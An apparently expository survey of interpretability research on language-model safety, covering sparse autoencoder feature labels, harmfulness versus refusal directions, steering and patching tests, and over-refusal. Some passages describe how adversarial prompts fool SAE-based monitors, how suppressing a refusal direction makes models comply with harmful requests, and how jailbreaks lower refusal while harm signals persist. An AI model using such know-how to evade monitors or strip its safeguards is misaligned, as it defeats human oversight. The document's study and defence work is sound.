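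Researchers usually find features by looking at which inputs activate them, then use those features to change outputs. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tested whether features found this way do change outputs, using eleven tasks and four pairs of models and sparse autoencoders from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. In one example, Gemma-2-9B completed "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the feature that a standard discovery score ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403.

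Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting what an ablation would do. The first fits a line relating a feature's strength to the model's output across ordinary prompts and reads the prediction off the slope. The second uses the model's gradient, which states how fast the output would change with each number in the activation:

estimated effect = average over prompts of (edit · gradient)

Here the edit is the change the ablation makes to the activation. Among ablations that had some effect, the gradient predicted the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases, and the fitted line did so in 17% to 35%. The line did worse than chance, possibly because a line fitted at the last token predicts no change for a feature that is active only earlier in the prompt.

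Guo and colleagues also proved that the problem extends beyond one score. An ablation or a steering vector can move an activation in a direction along which activations never vary on ordinary prompts, so observing the model on those prompts gives no information about how it responds to the move. The proof covers differences between average activations, which Habibi and colleagues used to choose their 75 features. The conclusion applies to features chosen this way, although the tasks were not about harm.

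Even a feature with a real effect may not have the same effect every time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) removed the same feature from Gemma-2-2B in many contexts and recorded how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. Removing a feature seldom changed the scores in the same way across contexts.

Hoang and colleagues explain some of the variation with the distinction between values and pointers in programming. Value-like features carry fixed information, such as the country a city is in, while pointer-like features support an operation on whatever the prompt supplies, such as finding an earlier sequence of words and copying the word that followed it. Removing value-like features more often produced changes with a recognisable structure, though usually along several directions instead of one. Removing pointer-like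 features mostly produced scattered changes, as expected if the word to be copied is different each time.

A label that names a concept may or may not fit a harm-related feature. Suppose a developer's instructions sort requests into "allowed" and "forbidden", and a feature helps the model look up which list a request is on. The feature would be active on both harmful and harmless requests, and no concept label would fit it, even though the model's refusals might depend on it.

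A third approach, used by Liu and Deng (2026) in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, doesn't require passages of text. They compare a feature's encoder vector w_i with the model's input vector for each token, which shows what words should activate the feature. They compare its decoder vector d_i with the vectors that turn activations into next-token scores, which shows what words it should promote. They called a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and its scores were concentrated on a few tokens. One feature in Gemma-2-9B promoted "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and related words.

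On the output side, an average of 24% of features in Gemma-2-2B and 26% in Gemma-2-9B passed. These percentages depend on thresholds that Liu and Deng set at the median of one layer, so they don't measure how many features have meanings. A language model judge agreed well with the classification (average kappa 0.83). Liu and Deng also ablated semantic features and compared each with a non-semantic feature of similar size at the same token. In 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer, the semantic feature had the larger effect on the token it was supposed to promote.

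The method works best for features tied to particular words. A deception feature might have no characteristic spelling and promote no particular token, so it would fail the test even if its label were right. It could still influence the model by changing what later layers attend to, and Liu and Deng measure this effect separately.

### Random features and altered prompts

Features that have learned little can also get good label scores, which makes those scores less convincing. Korznikov and colleagues restricted the training of SAEs in three ways. They fixed the decoder vectors at random values, fixed the encoder vectors at random values, or let the decoder vectors move only a limited distance from their random starting points. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on labels, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to identify a concept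 such as sentiment, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing facts, such as moving Paris to Japan without changing the language spoken there.

These results are less damaging to SAEs than they may seem, because the closest matches on labels and editing came from the third version, which was still partly trained. Its decoder vectors had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with their starting points, but a vector of length 1 can satisfy this and still have a learned part of length 0.6 perpendicular to its starting point. The encoder, which determines which passages activate a feature, was also free to learn. When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features had labels scoring above 0.7. Still, the experiment shows that a high label score is poor evidence that d_i is a direction the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues describe their findings as a criticism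 of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

A second experiment tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known directions, so that the results could be checked against the true directions. When some directions were much rarer than others, three of four SAE designs found only 7% to 9% of all the directions, although they captured about 71% of the variance. The fourth found 43%. Nearly all the directions the SAEs found were common ones. A rare kind of harm may therefore have no feature of its own, even in an SAE that reconstructs activations well.

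Labels can also fail under deliberate attack. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets out four scenarios in which an attacker alters a prompt to change which features are active. It concludes that current SAEs are not robust enough to interpret or monitor language models reliably. An attacker could, for example, make a harmful request produce a harmless-looking set of features. The active features alone would not show whether the attack had changed only the SAE's output or the model's behavior too, so researchers also have to check the model's answers.

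### Whether each feature stands for one concept

All these tests assume that a feature has a right label. *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, an essay by a member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, questions this assumption. According to the essay, networks represent many things as directions, but they may not represent everything this way, and each direction may not have a single meaning that people can understand in isolation.

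Part of the argument is that concepts have no natural size. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. If a model represents coloured shapes with three directions for colours and three for shapes, a large enough SAE may learn nine features, one for each combination, and so miss that the model represents colour and shape separately. Some directions may also have a clear job inside the model but correspond to nothing in its input or output, like a loop counter in a computer program. And a feature's meaning may depend on where the model uses it. In small models, the essay's author found features that tracked whether a noun was singular or plural in one grammatical task, though the examples that activated them most strongly suggested something narrower.

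The geometry that Zhang, Lin and colleagues describe gives another reason for doubt. In the basic kind of SAE, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose that, along some line in activation space, poison recipes sit at −2, cake recipes at 0 and bomb recipes at 2. Any feature active on both the poison and bomb recipes must also be active on the cake recipes. An SAE would need at least two features to pick out the harmful recipes without the cake recipes, and neither feature would mean "harmful".

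More radically, the essay argues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that a system can know or pursue something without representing it explicitly. A chess program may choose the stronger of two moves through a long search of possible games, with no internal state that contains the reason. Bacteria behave as if they had the goal of leaving descendants, but they don't explicitly represent that goal. If deception works like this in some model, checking every feature would not find it. The essay accepts that features are useful for finding examples of worrying behaviour, and objects mainly to treating a catalogue of them as a guarantee of safety.

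One commenter replied that existing methods may not be able to tell apart a network that doesn't represent everything as directions and a network that does, but with directions people can't understand. The essay's author agreed that the experiment would be hard to design, and added that large SAEs ought to converge on a true set of features if one existed, but researchers had not observed this even in toy models.

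Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, report evidence of such convergence. They assume that each text's representation is a sum of a few basic features, and prove that under certain conditions larger SAEs should recover more of these features, starting with the most common. They tested the prediction on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 features had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072 features. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features. Some general features that disappeared through splitting came back in still larger SAEs, so splitting may partly result from using SAEs that are too small.

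These results answer the objection that features are just products of the SAE's size and training data. They are weaker evidence against the other objections, because a stable feature may still not match any human concept. Embedding models also don't write replies to users, as chat models do. A chat model could mislead people through many small habits, such as agreeing too readily or leaving out bad news, and still have no feature whose correct label is "deception".

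## Steering tests that separate judging a request harmful from refusing it

The best-known direction in research on refusal is called the "refusal direction" because of its effect on a model's output. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues reported that a single direction controls refusal in a range of open chat models. They found that strengthening it makes a model decline harmless requests, and suppressing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

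This finding did not establish whether the direction represents "refuse", "this request is harmful", or something else that leads a model to decline. Arditi and colleagues computed the direction from harmful and harmless requests, and chat models refuse nearly all the harmful ones and answer nearly all the harmless ones. The direction could therefore mix harm with refusal, as the invented probe mixed harm with phrasing.

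The overlap can be almost complete in real models. Reblitz-Richardson found a cosine of 0.977 between the harm direction and the refusal direction at the last token of the request in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Because the two directions come from largely the same examples, Reblitz-Richardson considers it nearly tautological to say that refusal depends on harm at that position.

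Arditi and colleagues used the term "refusal direction" to describe what the direction does, and allowed that it might represent harm or danger. According to Zhao and colleagues, later work often assumed that it represented harmfulness and used it to predict which requests were harmful.

### Four groups of requests at two positions

Zhao and colleagues looked for requests where the model's decision to refuse or accept did not match whether the request was harmful. They sorted plainly worded requests into four groups, according to whether the request was harmful and whether the model refused it. Two groups contain the usual cases, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it accepted. The other two contain the model's mistakes, harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

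Zhao and colleagues recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat software's marker tokens. The model has the full request available at both positions, so any difference between the activations comes from processing over the markers. The researchers suspected that the refusal forms there because they had noticed refusals depend heavily on the markers.

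At each position, the usual cases defined two clusters. The researchers then measured which cluster the mistakes were closer to:

| Mistake | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The mistakes therefore group by harmfulness at the end of the request and by the model's behaviour at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues also tried several neighbouring tokens, but the last token of the request was the only one where both kinds of mistake fell on the side that matched their harmfulness in every model.

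This is good evidence that the activations at the end of the request don't simply track a coming refusal. It may also be evidence that they don't track harm-related words. If the models refused harmless requests because of alarming vocabulary, as Röttger and colleagues found with *XSTest*, a direction that tracked vocabulary would have put those requests in the harmful cluster. But this second conclusion depends on why the models refused these particular requests, and the clusters could still reflect a difference in phrasing.

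Activations at the end of the prompt are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues point out that these activations might still cluster by harmfulness, with the model misjudging some requests. If it mistook a harmless request for a dangerous one, it would place the request among the harmful ones and then refuse it. Clustering alone therefore can't show whether the model has misjudged the request or has only decided to decline it.

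Zhao and colleagues also found that jailbreak prompts had a low refusal score at the end of the prompt, while the harmfulness score at the end of the request stayed high for some types of jailbreak. They describe these scores as the model's "beliefs", a description that requires separate justification. They also built a detector from the harmfulness clusters and report that, on Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of prompts that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to screen prompts.

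### What a low cosine can show

The harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 are nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.1, according to conference slides by Zhao and colleagues. Reblitz-Richardson found a similar cosine, 0.16, in GPT-OSS-20B between the harm direction and a refusal direction taken from later in the text.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) shows that intervening on one direction can affect another even when the two are orthogonal. The later layers are not linear, so they can turn a change along one direction into a change along another. In the experiments on Llama 2, for example, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests made the model refuse them, even though that direction barely overlaps with the refusal direction.

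Whether a cosine counts as low also depends on the model. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, compared pairs of random directions drawn with the same pattern of variation as each model's activations. In OLMo-3, 95% of the cosines were below 0.26. That cutoff was 0.90 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.995 in Qwen2.5-7B, where a single coordinate of the activation accounts for 59% of the variance.

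One large number can make two different directions look nearly identical. For example, the vectors (100, 3, 0) and (100, 0, 3) have a cosine of 0.999, but without the first number they are perpendicular. Reblitz-Richardson corrects for this by dividing each number by its typical spread before comparing directions. Without that correction, a cosine of 0.9 between "harm" and "refusal" might be meaningless in Llama but highly informative in OLMo.

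### The reply-inversion task

Plain steering also can't show whether a direction represents harmfulness or refusal. Zhao and colleagues added each direction to the activations of harmless requests, and both made the models refuse. A model could refuse because the added direction made it judge the request harmful, or because the direction triggered refusal itself.

Their solution was to change what the model has to say when it considers a request harmful. In the reply-inversion task, the prompt states that a user wants to make a cake, for example, and then asks whether this could cause harm. The model must answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. A verdict of harm, which normally leads to a refusal, now requires an affirmative answer. The two readings of a direction therefore make opposite predictions about the cake:

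| Effect of adding the direction | Cake request alone | Question about the cake | Question about a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect | Helps | "No" | "Certainly" |
| Makes the request seem harmful | Refuses | "Certainly" | "Certainly" |
| Favours words of refusal | Refuses | "No" | "No" |

The harmfulness direction changed the answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly". Subtracting it from the question about the bomb changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". The refusal direction generally left the answer about the cake at "No", and in the slides' example it also changed the answer about the bomb to "No".

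The case for the harmfulness direction rests on combining plain steering with reply inversion. The direction produced "Certainly", which it could not have done if it merely favoured words like "sorry" and "no". It also made the model decline to help with the cake, which should not have happened if it merely favoured affirmative words. A change in the model's judgement of the request's harmfulness explains both results.

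The bomb question is more informative about the refusal direction than the cake question. An unsteered model already answers "No" about the cake, so another "No" could mean that the steering did nothing. Steering changed the answer about the bomb from "Certainly" to one that denies harm. If the direction represented harm, the answer would have stayed "Certainly". The result also doesn't fit the earlier model with separate variables for harm and declining, because in that model changing the decision to decline doesn't affect the answer about harm. It does fit a simpler description, in which the direction makes negative words more likely.

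That preference for negative words could also hide an effect on the model's judgement of harm. The refusal direction might make the cake seem slightly more harmful while favouring "No" so strongly that the answer never changes. Neutral answer labels, such as the A and B used in David and Fomin's probing experiments, would help to reveal this, because there is no obvious reason why a direction that favours words of refusal would favour either letter.

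The task also doesn't rule out most of the other things the harmfulness direction might represent. If the direction tracked alarming words, adding it to the cake request would have much the same effect as inserting "bomb" into the text, so the model would refuse and would answer "Certainly" to the question about harm. A direction for what policy forbids could easily do the same. To separate these possibilities, a researcher could keep the steering and change the question, asking whether the request mentions a weapon, breaks the provider's rules or is morally wrong. A direction for harm should change the answer about harm more than the answers to these other questions.

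### Whether answering "No" is a refusal

A reader of the researchers' online write-up objected to how they scored the reply-inversion task. In the plain steering experiments, they counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a standard phrase such as "Sorry", but in this task they counted the answer "No". A model that answers "No" when asked whether a cake could cause harm has answered the question instead of refusing to. The reader argued that the refusal direction had therefore failed to produce a refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal.

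Jiachen Zhao, the paper's first author, confirmed that the score counted "No" answers. Zhao said the name "refusal direction" describes a function, because steering along it leads a model to decline in some contexts and to produce other words with a negative meaning in others. Zhao agreed that this may be shallower than a true refusal, and suggested studying whether models represent the idea of declining to answer or have only learned to produce certain words. Without the fixed choice of answers, Zhao expected that the model would sometimes ignore the question and decline, and sometimes answer with something like "No".

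The objection only slightly weakens the result for the harmfulness direction, because that result depends on the change to "Certainly". It matters more for what the refusal direction represents, because "coming refusal" could mean either a decision not to help or a tendency to write negative words. Zhao and colleagues' results fit the second meaning at least as well. A question whose helpful answer is "No" would separate the two. If someone asks "Do I need a licence to bake at home?" and the answer is no, steering along a direction that represents a decision not to help should make the model decline to answer, while steering along one that favours negative words should make it more likely to answer correctly.

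### Vector length and random directions

In September 2026 Reblitz-Richardson reported a partial replication. Adding a harm direction reversed the judgement in 33% of replies from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and 23% from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In a stricter test that matched the lengths of the vectors and included a random direction for comparison, the harm direction reversed none of Llama's judgements and pushed its replies slightly towards "safe", the opposite of the expected effect.

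A longer vector moves the activation further, and differences between averages can vary greatly in length across layers and tokens. If the harmfulness vector has length 3 and the refusal vector length 12, adding each once moves the activation four times as far along the refusal direction as along the harmfulness direction. A difference in the results could then come from the vectors' lengths rather than their directions. Scaling both vectors to the same length rules out this explanation.

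Steering with a random vector of the same length controls for the possibility that any large enough push disturbs a model. If a harm direction changes 23% of answers and random directions of the same length change 20%, only the remaining three percentage points could be due to anything specific to harm. A push that is too small can also miss a real effect. Reblitz-Richardson attributes an earlier failure to find any effect of the harm direction to the size of the vector.

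The choice of random directions also affects how strict the control is. A direction drawn uniformly at random will mostly point where activations hardly vary, so it may have little effect on the model. Drawing directions that follow the natural variation of the activations gives a harder test. But in a model like Qwen2.5-7B, where one number dominates the activations, nearly all such directions point the same way, so the activations need rescaling first.

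Reblitz-Richardson bases the causal claim on the Qwen result and mentions the stricter control only for Llama. Steering along the harm direction also left two thirds of Qwen's replies unchanged. The Llama result makes the finding by Zhao and colleagues look less general, but it doesn't directly contradict them because they used Llama 2 and an earlier version of Llama 3. The obvious next step would be to repeat the original experiments with matched lengths and random directions.

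### Activations that no text produces

Steering can also put a model into a state that no request would produce. In the earlier example with two numbers per activation, the average projection on the harmfulness direction was 4.8 for harmful requests and −0.2 for harmless ones. Adding 5 units along that direction to the activation of an average harmless request raises its projection to 4.8, the harmful average. Adding 20 raises it to 19.8, about four times that average. If the model then refuses, the cause may be the effect on later layers of an extreme value that never occurred in training.

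Even the smaller push creates an unusual combination, because the rest of the activation still represents a cake. Patching avoids part of this problem by copying values from another real request.

A steering test is more convincing if the smallest effective push stays within the natural range of the model's activations and larger pushes have steadily larger effects. The size of a push has to be judged separately for each model. In one set of experiments on inducing refusal, the researchers scaled the steering directions to length 1, then multiplied them by 100 for Gemma 2, 15 for Qwen and 2.5 for Llama 3. These multipliers are a poor guide to which model is easiest to steer unless they are compared with the size of each model's activations.

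### Effects in only one direction

If a direction represents harm, increasing it should make the model judge harmless requests as harmful, and decreasing it should make the model judge harmful requests as harmless. The cake and bomb examples pass this test. If only one of these effects appears, the result is harder to interpret, because a general change in the model's caution could produce it.

Reblitz-Richardson tested a moral-judgement direction in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, computed from the difference between activations that precede approving and disapproving verdicts. The unaltered model refused 62 of 100 harmful requests. Removing the direction from the activations made it refuse 12 more and accept none that it had refused. Removing each of five random directions changed no decisions, and removing a direction for the assistant's tone of voice changed one, so general damage to the model is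 unlikely to explain the extra refusals.

The result could mean that the model uses moral judgement when it decides whether to refuse, or only that the direction lies close to the part of the model that produces refusals. Reblitz-Richardson suggests checking whether the model was already close to refusing the 12 requests, but has not run this test.

In the same experiment, removing the refusal direction at one layer unexpectedly made the model refuse more often. It changed 50 decisions, 33 towards refusal and 17 towards compliance, and all the changed replies were coherent. A direction that causes refusals when added may therefore not behave like a simple switch, and its name can accurately describe the effect of adding it but mislead readers about the effect of removing it.

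### More than one kind of refusal

Chat models also refuse requests for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is incomplete or asks for something the model cannot do. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed separate directions for 11 categories of refusal. Some categories covered hate speech or help with crime, while others covered unanswerable questions, unsupported tasks, or questions that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

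Two of these directions can have a cosine of 0.5 even when the two kinds of refused request differ from each other as much as they differ from harmless requests. This is because most of the directions start from the average of the same set of harmless prompts. If the averages of two refused sets are as far from each other as each is from the harmless average, the three points form an equilateral triangle, so the angle between the two directions is 60 degrees and its cosine is 0.5.

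Joad and colleagues then steered three models along each direction, using 200 prompts split equally among the four groups from Zhao and colleagues' clustering. The prompts were chosen so that the unsteered models refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. On Gemma, every direction raised both refusal rates to between 92% and 100%. This included the direction for incomplete requests, so a direction can evidently produce refusals of harmful requests without having any content about harm.

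Joad and colleagues conclude that all the directions act as a single control for whether the model refuses, but their results support this less firmly than they suggest. Differences between the directions can't be seen when the model refuses nearly every prompt, and the one clear exception appeared where the model refused fewer prompts. On Qwen, the direction for incomplete requests left both refusal rates at about 50%, so it had practically no effect at that strength.

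The directions did produce differently worded refusals. Steering with the direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion, and the direction for questions that treat the model as a person produced reminders that it isn't human. Directions from safety datasets produced replies about danger and illegality. A score that counts only refusals doesn't capture these differences. The reasons a model gives are useful clues to a direction's content, but they aren't proof, since steering may favour the words of a particular kind of refusal without changing why the model refuses.

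Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find a small group of features shared across the categories and many more specific to one or a few. Steering with the top refusal features again raised refusals of both kinds, while randomly chosen features had much weaker and less regular effects. The automatic labels for some shared features depended on the prompts, with the same feature getting a label about harm from one dataset and a label about the model's limited abilities from another.

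### Harmless requests that models refuse

Over-refusal, in which a model declines a harmless request, is useful for testing these readings because the refusal is present and the harm is not. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, studied it with ordinary tasks applied to alarming text, such as analysing the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?" They computed two directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct:

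harmful refusal = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)

over-refusal = mean(harmless, refused) − mean(harmless, answered)

If the model refused harmless requests because it had mistaken them for harmful ones, the directions for over-refusals and correct refusals should be similar. Their cosine similarity was only 0.41 at layer 17, and part of that may arise because both directions were computed by subtracting the same average. Over-refusals also needed more dimensions to describe than correct refusals did, and their direction changed with the task.

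Maskey and colleagues found that the activations of wrongly refused requests stayed close to those of answered requests for the same task, so a refused translation looked, on the whole, like other translations. This seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that, at the end of the prompt, refused harmless requests were closer to refused harmful ones. But the two studies used different prompts, and Zhao and colleagues compared distances to two clusters, while Maskey and colleagues looked at the overall arrangement of the activations, which depended mostly on the task. A small shift towards refusal could change which cluster a request was closer to while barely affecting the overall arrangement.

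The evidence for dependence on the task is fairly thin, since the 48 over-refusals in the main dataset came from only two tasks, sentiment analysis and translation. Maskey and colleagues' probes distinguished correct refusals from over-refusals almost perfectly as early as the first layer, but the researchers warn that the two kinds of prompt also differed in wording and source.

Steering with the harmful-refusal direction affected correct refusals more than mistaken ones, so it was a poor way to correct over-refusal. A correction designed for each task worked better. This supports the view that many over-refusals do not come from the same state as correct refusals, but it doesn't show that the model classified the requests as harmless. Adding the reply-inversion question could help test this. If the model's answer is that translating the sentence could not cause harm, and it then refuses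 to translate it, its decision to refuse does not match its verdict on harm.

### Training the two directions to work together

The separation that Zhao and colleagues found between harmfulness and refusal can be a safety problem, because a model may register that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. *HARC* (2026) introduces a fine-tuning method that couples the two directions, both while the model reads the prompt and while it writes the response, and reports that this improves safety without a loss of general abilities. *HARC* describes jailbreaks as suppressing both directions before the model begins to answer, whereas Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks left the harmfulness signal strong.

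Training that couples harm judgments to refusal could also change what researchers can infer from the harm and refusal directions. If the training only makes a verdict of harm lead more reliably to refusal, the reply-inversion task should still separate the two directions, because steering along the refusal direction would not change the verdict. If the training merges them, steering along the merged direction would change both the verdict and the refusal. A monitor reading that direction might then lose the harm signal whenever a jailbreak suppressed refusal. Researchers would have to repeat the steering tests after the training, since a direction may no longer represent what it was named for.

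## Patching tests of what the refusal decision reads

Patching replaces some of the model's internal values on one request with values it computed on another real request, whereas in a steering test the researcher chooses the vector and its length. A change in the output shows that it depended on something that differs between the two requests. Patching tests Harding's use condition more directly than steering does, because it replaces the model's information about one request with its information about another.

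Reblitz-Richardson used patching to find out what the refusal decision in chat models "reads", meaning which information changes the decision when it is patched. A model might refuse because of the moral understanding it uses to judge right and wrong, or because of a much narrower signal of harm. Comparing directions can't settle this, because two decisions can have different directions and still depend on the same information. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, the refusal direction and a direction that separates approving from disapproving verdicts have a cosine of only 0.10 at the last token before the answer, which is compatible with either explanation.

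### Request pairs and the moral subspace

The patches run between two similarly worded requests, one harmful and one harmless. A typical pair is "Help me plan how to embezzle funds from my employer without getting caught" and a request for help handling the employer's funds honestly. Reblitz-Richardson began with 23 pairs, then wrote 48 more and added the 19 that passed a screening test, for a total of 42.

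The moral content comes from three datasets of short texts. Moral Stories describes people's actions, Understanding Fables has narratives with a moral, and ETHICS has everyday statements about conduct. For each dataset, Reblitz-Richardson subtracted the average activation for neutral texts from the average for moral ones. A moral text might be "She returned the extra change the cashier had handed her by mistake", with a neutral counterpart in which she counted the change. The three resulting directions are clearly distinct, and their combinations form the moral subspace. This subspace separates moral texts from neutral ones, which is different from separating good acts from bad ones.

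To vary the size of the patched subspace in the main experiment, Reblitz-Richardson took the difference between each moral text and its neutral counterpart and found the 16 directions along which these differences vary most. A patch can cover the top 1, 3, 8 or 16 directions, with each larger set containing the smaller ones. For comparison, Reblitz-Richardson also patched a harm direction taken from the last token of the request. This direction lies only partly inside the moral subspace.

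### The restricted-transfer coefficient

A patch limited to k directions changes the activation only along those directions and leaves the rest as it was. Reblitz-Richardson measures its effect as a share of the effect of the full patch:

R(k) = change from patching k directions / change from the full patch

For example, the earlier cake and bomb requests had activations of (1, −1) and (4, 3). Suppose the refusal score is twice the first number plus the second, so the cake request scores 1 and the bomb request 11. Copying only the bomb request's first number into the cake run gives (4, −1) and a score of 7. The score rises by 6 of the 10 points between the two requests, so R is 0.6. Copying only the second number gives an R of 0.4.

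Reblitz-Richardson calculates R separately for refusal and for moral judgment. For refusal, the outcome is the activation's projection onto the refusal direction at the last token before the answer. For moral judgment, it is the projection at the same token onto the direction for approving or disapproving verdicts. The experiment therefore measures changes in internal states that normally accompany a refusal or a verdict, rather than counting refusals.

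### Refusal levels off while judgment keeps rising

The results for OLMo-3 are as follows, with 95% intervals for refusal:

| Directions patched | Judgment | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 moral direction | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 moral directions | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 moral directions | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 moral directions | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |
| The harm direction alone | – | 0.33 |

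Patching random directions had almost no effect. The refusal figures combine all 42 pairs, while the judgment figures come from a subset common to both rounds of the experiment.

Patching three moral directions transfers about a quarter of the effect on refusal. Adding thirteen more doesn't increase that share, but the effect on judgment keeps growing. Patching the harm direction alone transfers slightly more of the effect on refusal than patching all 16 moral directions. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that OLMo's refusal decision uses a signal of harm and little other moral content, although the patches show that other moral content is available to the model. The same pattern appeared in each batch of pairs. With 16 directions, R for refusal was 0.27 in the original batch and 0.20 in the new one, but the gap between judgment and refusal in the new batch alone was too uncertain to support a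 conclusion.

The single top direction, in the first row, captures 97% of the average difference between moral and neutral texts, so a probe based on it should separate the two kinds of text well. Yet patching it barely changes either outcome, so a direction that works well for a probe may have little effect on what the model does.

That row also gives reason to doubt the name "moral subspace". All 16 directions capture 99% of the average difference, and the last fifteen add only about two percentage points of that. Yet those fifteen produce nearly all of the rise in judgment, from 0.05 to 0.66. They may represent varieties of moral content that cancel out in the average, or track other things that vary between the texts, such as their topic or the people in them. The high capture figures, which Reblitz-Richardson cites as evidence that the patches transfer moral content, don't settle this,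 because the first direction alone makes every later figure high. The failure of random directions doesn't settle it either, because a direction for topic would also do more than a random one.

### What the OLMo result leaves open

The size of the difference between judgment and refusal is uncertain. In a related comparison, which used the subspace built from the three datasets, Reblitz-Richardson found a difference of 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, so the data are compatible with no difference. This was expected from an estimate made before the experiment, which put the number of pairs needed to detect a difference at about 140. Reblitz-Richardson bases the claim on the plateau instead. The interval for refusal at 16 directions ends at 0.41, below the 0.66 for judgment, but this comparison ignores any uncertainty in the 0.66.

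The conclusion has also changed over time. In the companion paper on calibration, Reblitz-Richardson reports that an early analysis of 11 pairs suggested refusal depended on features outside the moral subspace. With 23 pairs, moral content appeared to transfer less to refusal than to judgment, and the test with growing sets of directions then suggested that refusal depended on harm. The changes were public and dated, which makes them easier to trust than unannounced ones, but they show how much the answer depended on the analysis.

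About 76% of the effect of the full patch comes from outside the 16 moral directions, and the harm direction alone leaves two thirds unexplained. The claim that refusal reads harm therefore applies only to the part of the effect that Reblitz-Richardson could identify. The rest could include effects of the request's topic, phrasing or particular words.

Harm may not explain all of the three-dataset subspace's effect on refusal. In the original 23 pairs, patching the subspace lowered the refusal projection by 0.0282, and patching the harm direction lowered it by 0.0261. Because these effects are so close, Reblitz-Richardson infers that almost all of the subspace's effect is due to harm. But two patches can have effects of similar size for different reasons, and the harm direction lies partly outside the subspace. When Reblitz-Richardson removed harm from the subspace and patched what remained,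 the refusal projection still fell by 0.0133, nearly half as much as with the full subspace. This figure is below the smallest effect the experiment was designed to detect, although its interval excludes zero. The results suggest that harm accounts for a good part of the subspace's influence on refusal, but they don't show whether it accounts for nearly all of it.

The comparison may also favour the harm direction because it comes from pairs of requests like the ones used for patching, while the moral directions come from stories and statements. A direction for "requests with criminal vocabulary" would have the same advantage, because the embezzlement request contains words that its harmless partner lacks. The patching result is therefore weak evidence that the harm direction represents harmfulness rather than harm-related words.

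OLMo's behaviour gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. Reblitz-Richardson wrote sets of requests with similar wording and increasingly harmful intent, from setting a monthly budget to laundering the proceeds of an illegal sale. OLMo refused about 17% of the most harmful ones, compared with 62 of 100 harmful requests in the ablation experiment described earlier. The two sets of requests differ in other ways too, but a model that relied on alarming words would probably refuse fewer harmful requests when they were worded much like harmless ones.

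### Llama, Qwen and GPT-OSS

The full experiment covers only OLMo. Smaller patching experiments on two other models gave different results. The table lists R for the moral directions, then R for refusal when the patch covers only the harm direction.

| Model | Refusal | Judgment | Harm direction alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3, layer 16 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| OLMo-3, layer 12 | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
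| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 12 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.54 | about 0.66 | 0.38 |

Llama's refusals seem to depend on broad moral content, which transfers to refusal about as well as it does to judgment, and much better than harm alone does. To check whether the moral directions were just harm in another form, Reblitz-Richardson compared them with four harm directions. These captured 21% of the moral content that drives Llama's refusals, no more than the 24% captured by four directions for positive and negative sentiment. Suppressing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral judgments from 75% to 60%, while suppressing random directions of the same size hardly changed it.

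The results depend heavily on which layer is patched. Reblitz-Richardson first patched layer 16, which sometimes raised Llama's refusal projection and sometimes lowered it. The same patches moved the judgment projection consistently, so the patching was working. Reblitz-Richardson found that Llama already refused nearly all the harmful requests in the pairs and that its refusal decision was fixed before layer 16. Reblitz-Richardson therefore discarded the result and moved to layer 12.

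At layer 12, however, OLMo looks less distinctive. Its refusal figure rises to 0.43 and its judgment figure falls to 0.53, a gap of only 0.10. Reblitz-Richardson still classes OLMo as relying on harm there, but treats a gap of 0.12 in Qwen as unresolved. OLMo still differs from Llama at layer 12, but the difference between refusal and judgment within OLMo depends heavily on where the patch is applied.

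Qwen's refusals depend on more than the single harm direction, but 19 pairs were too few to show whether the refusals depend on moral content as broadly as Qwen's judgments do. The interval for Qwen's gap runs from −0.04 to 0.25.

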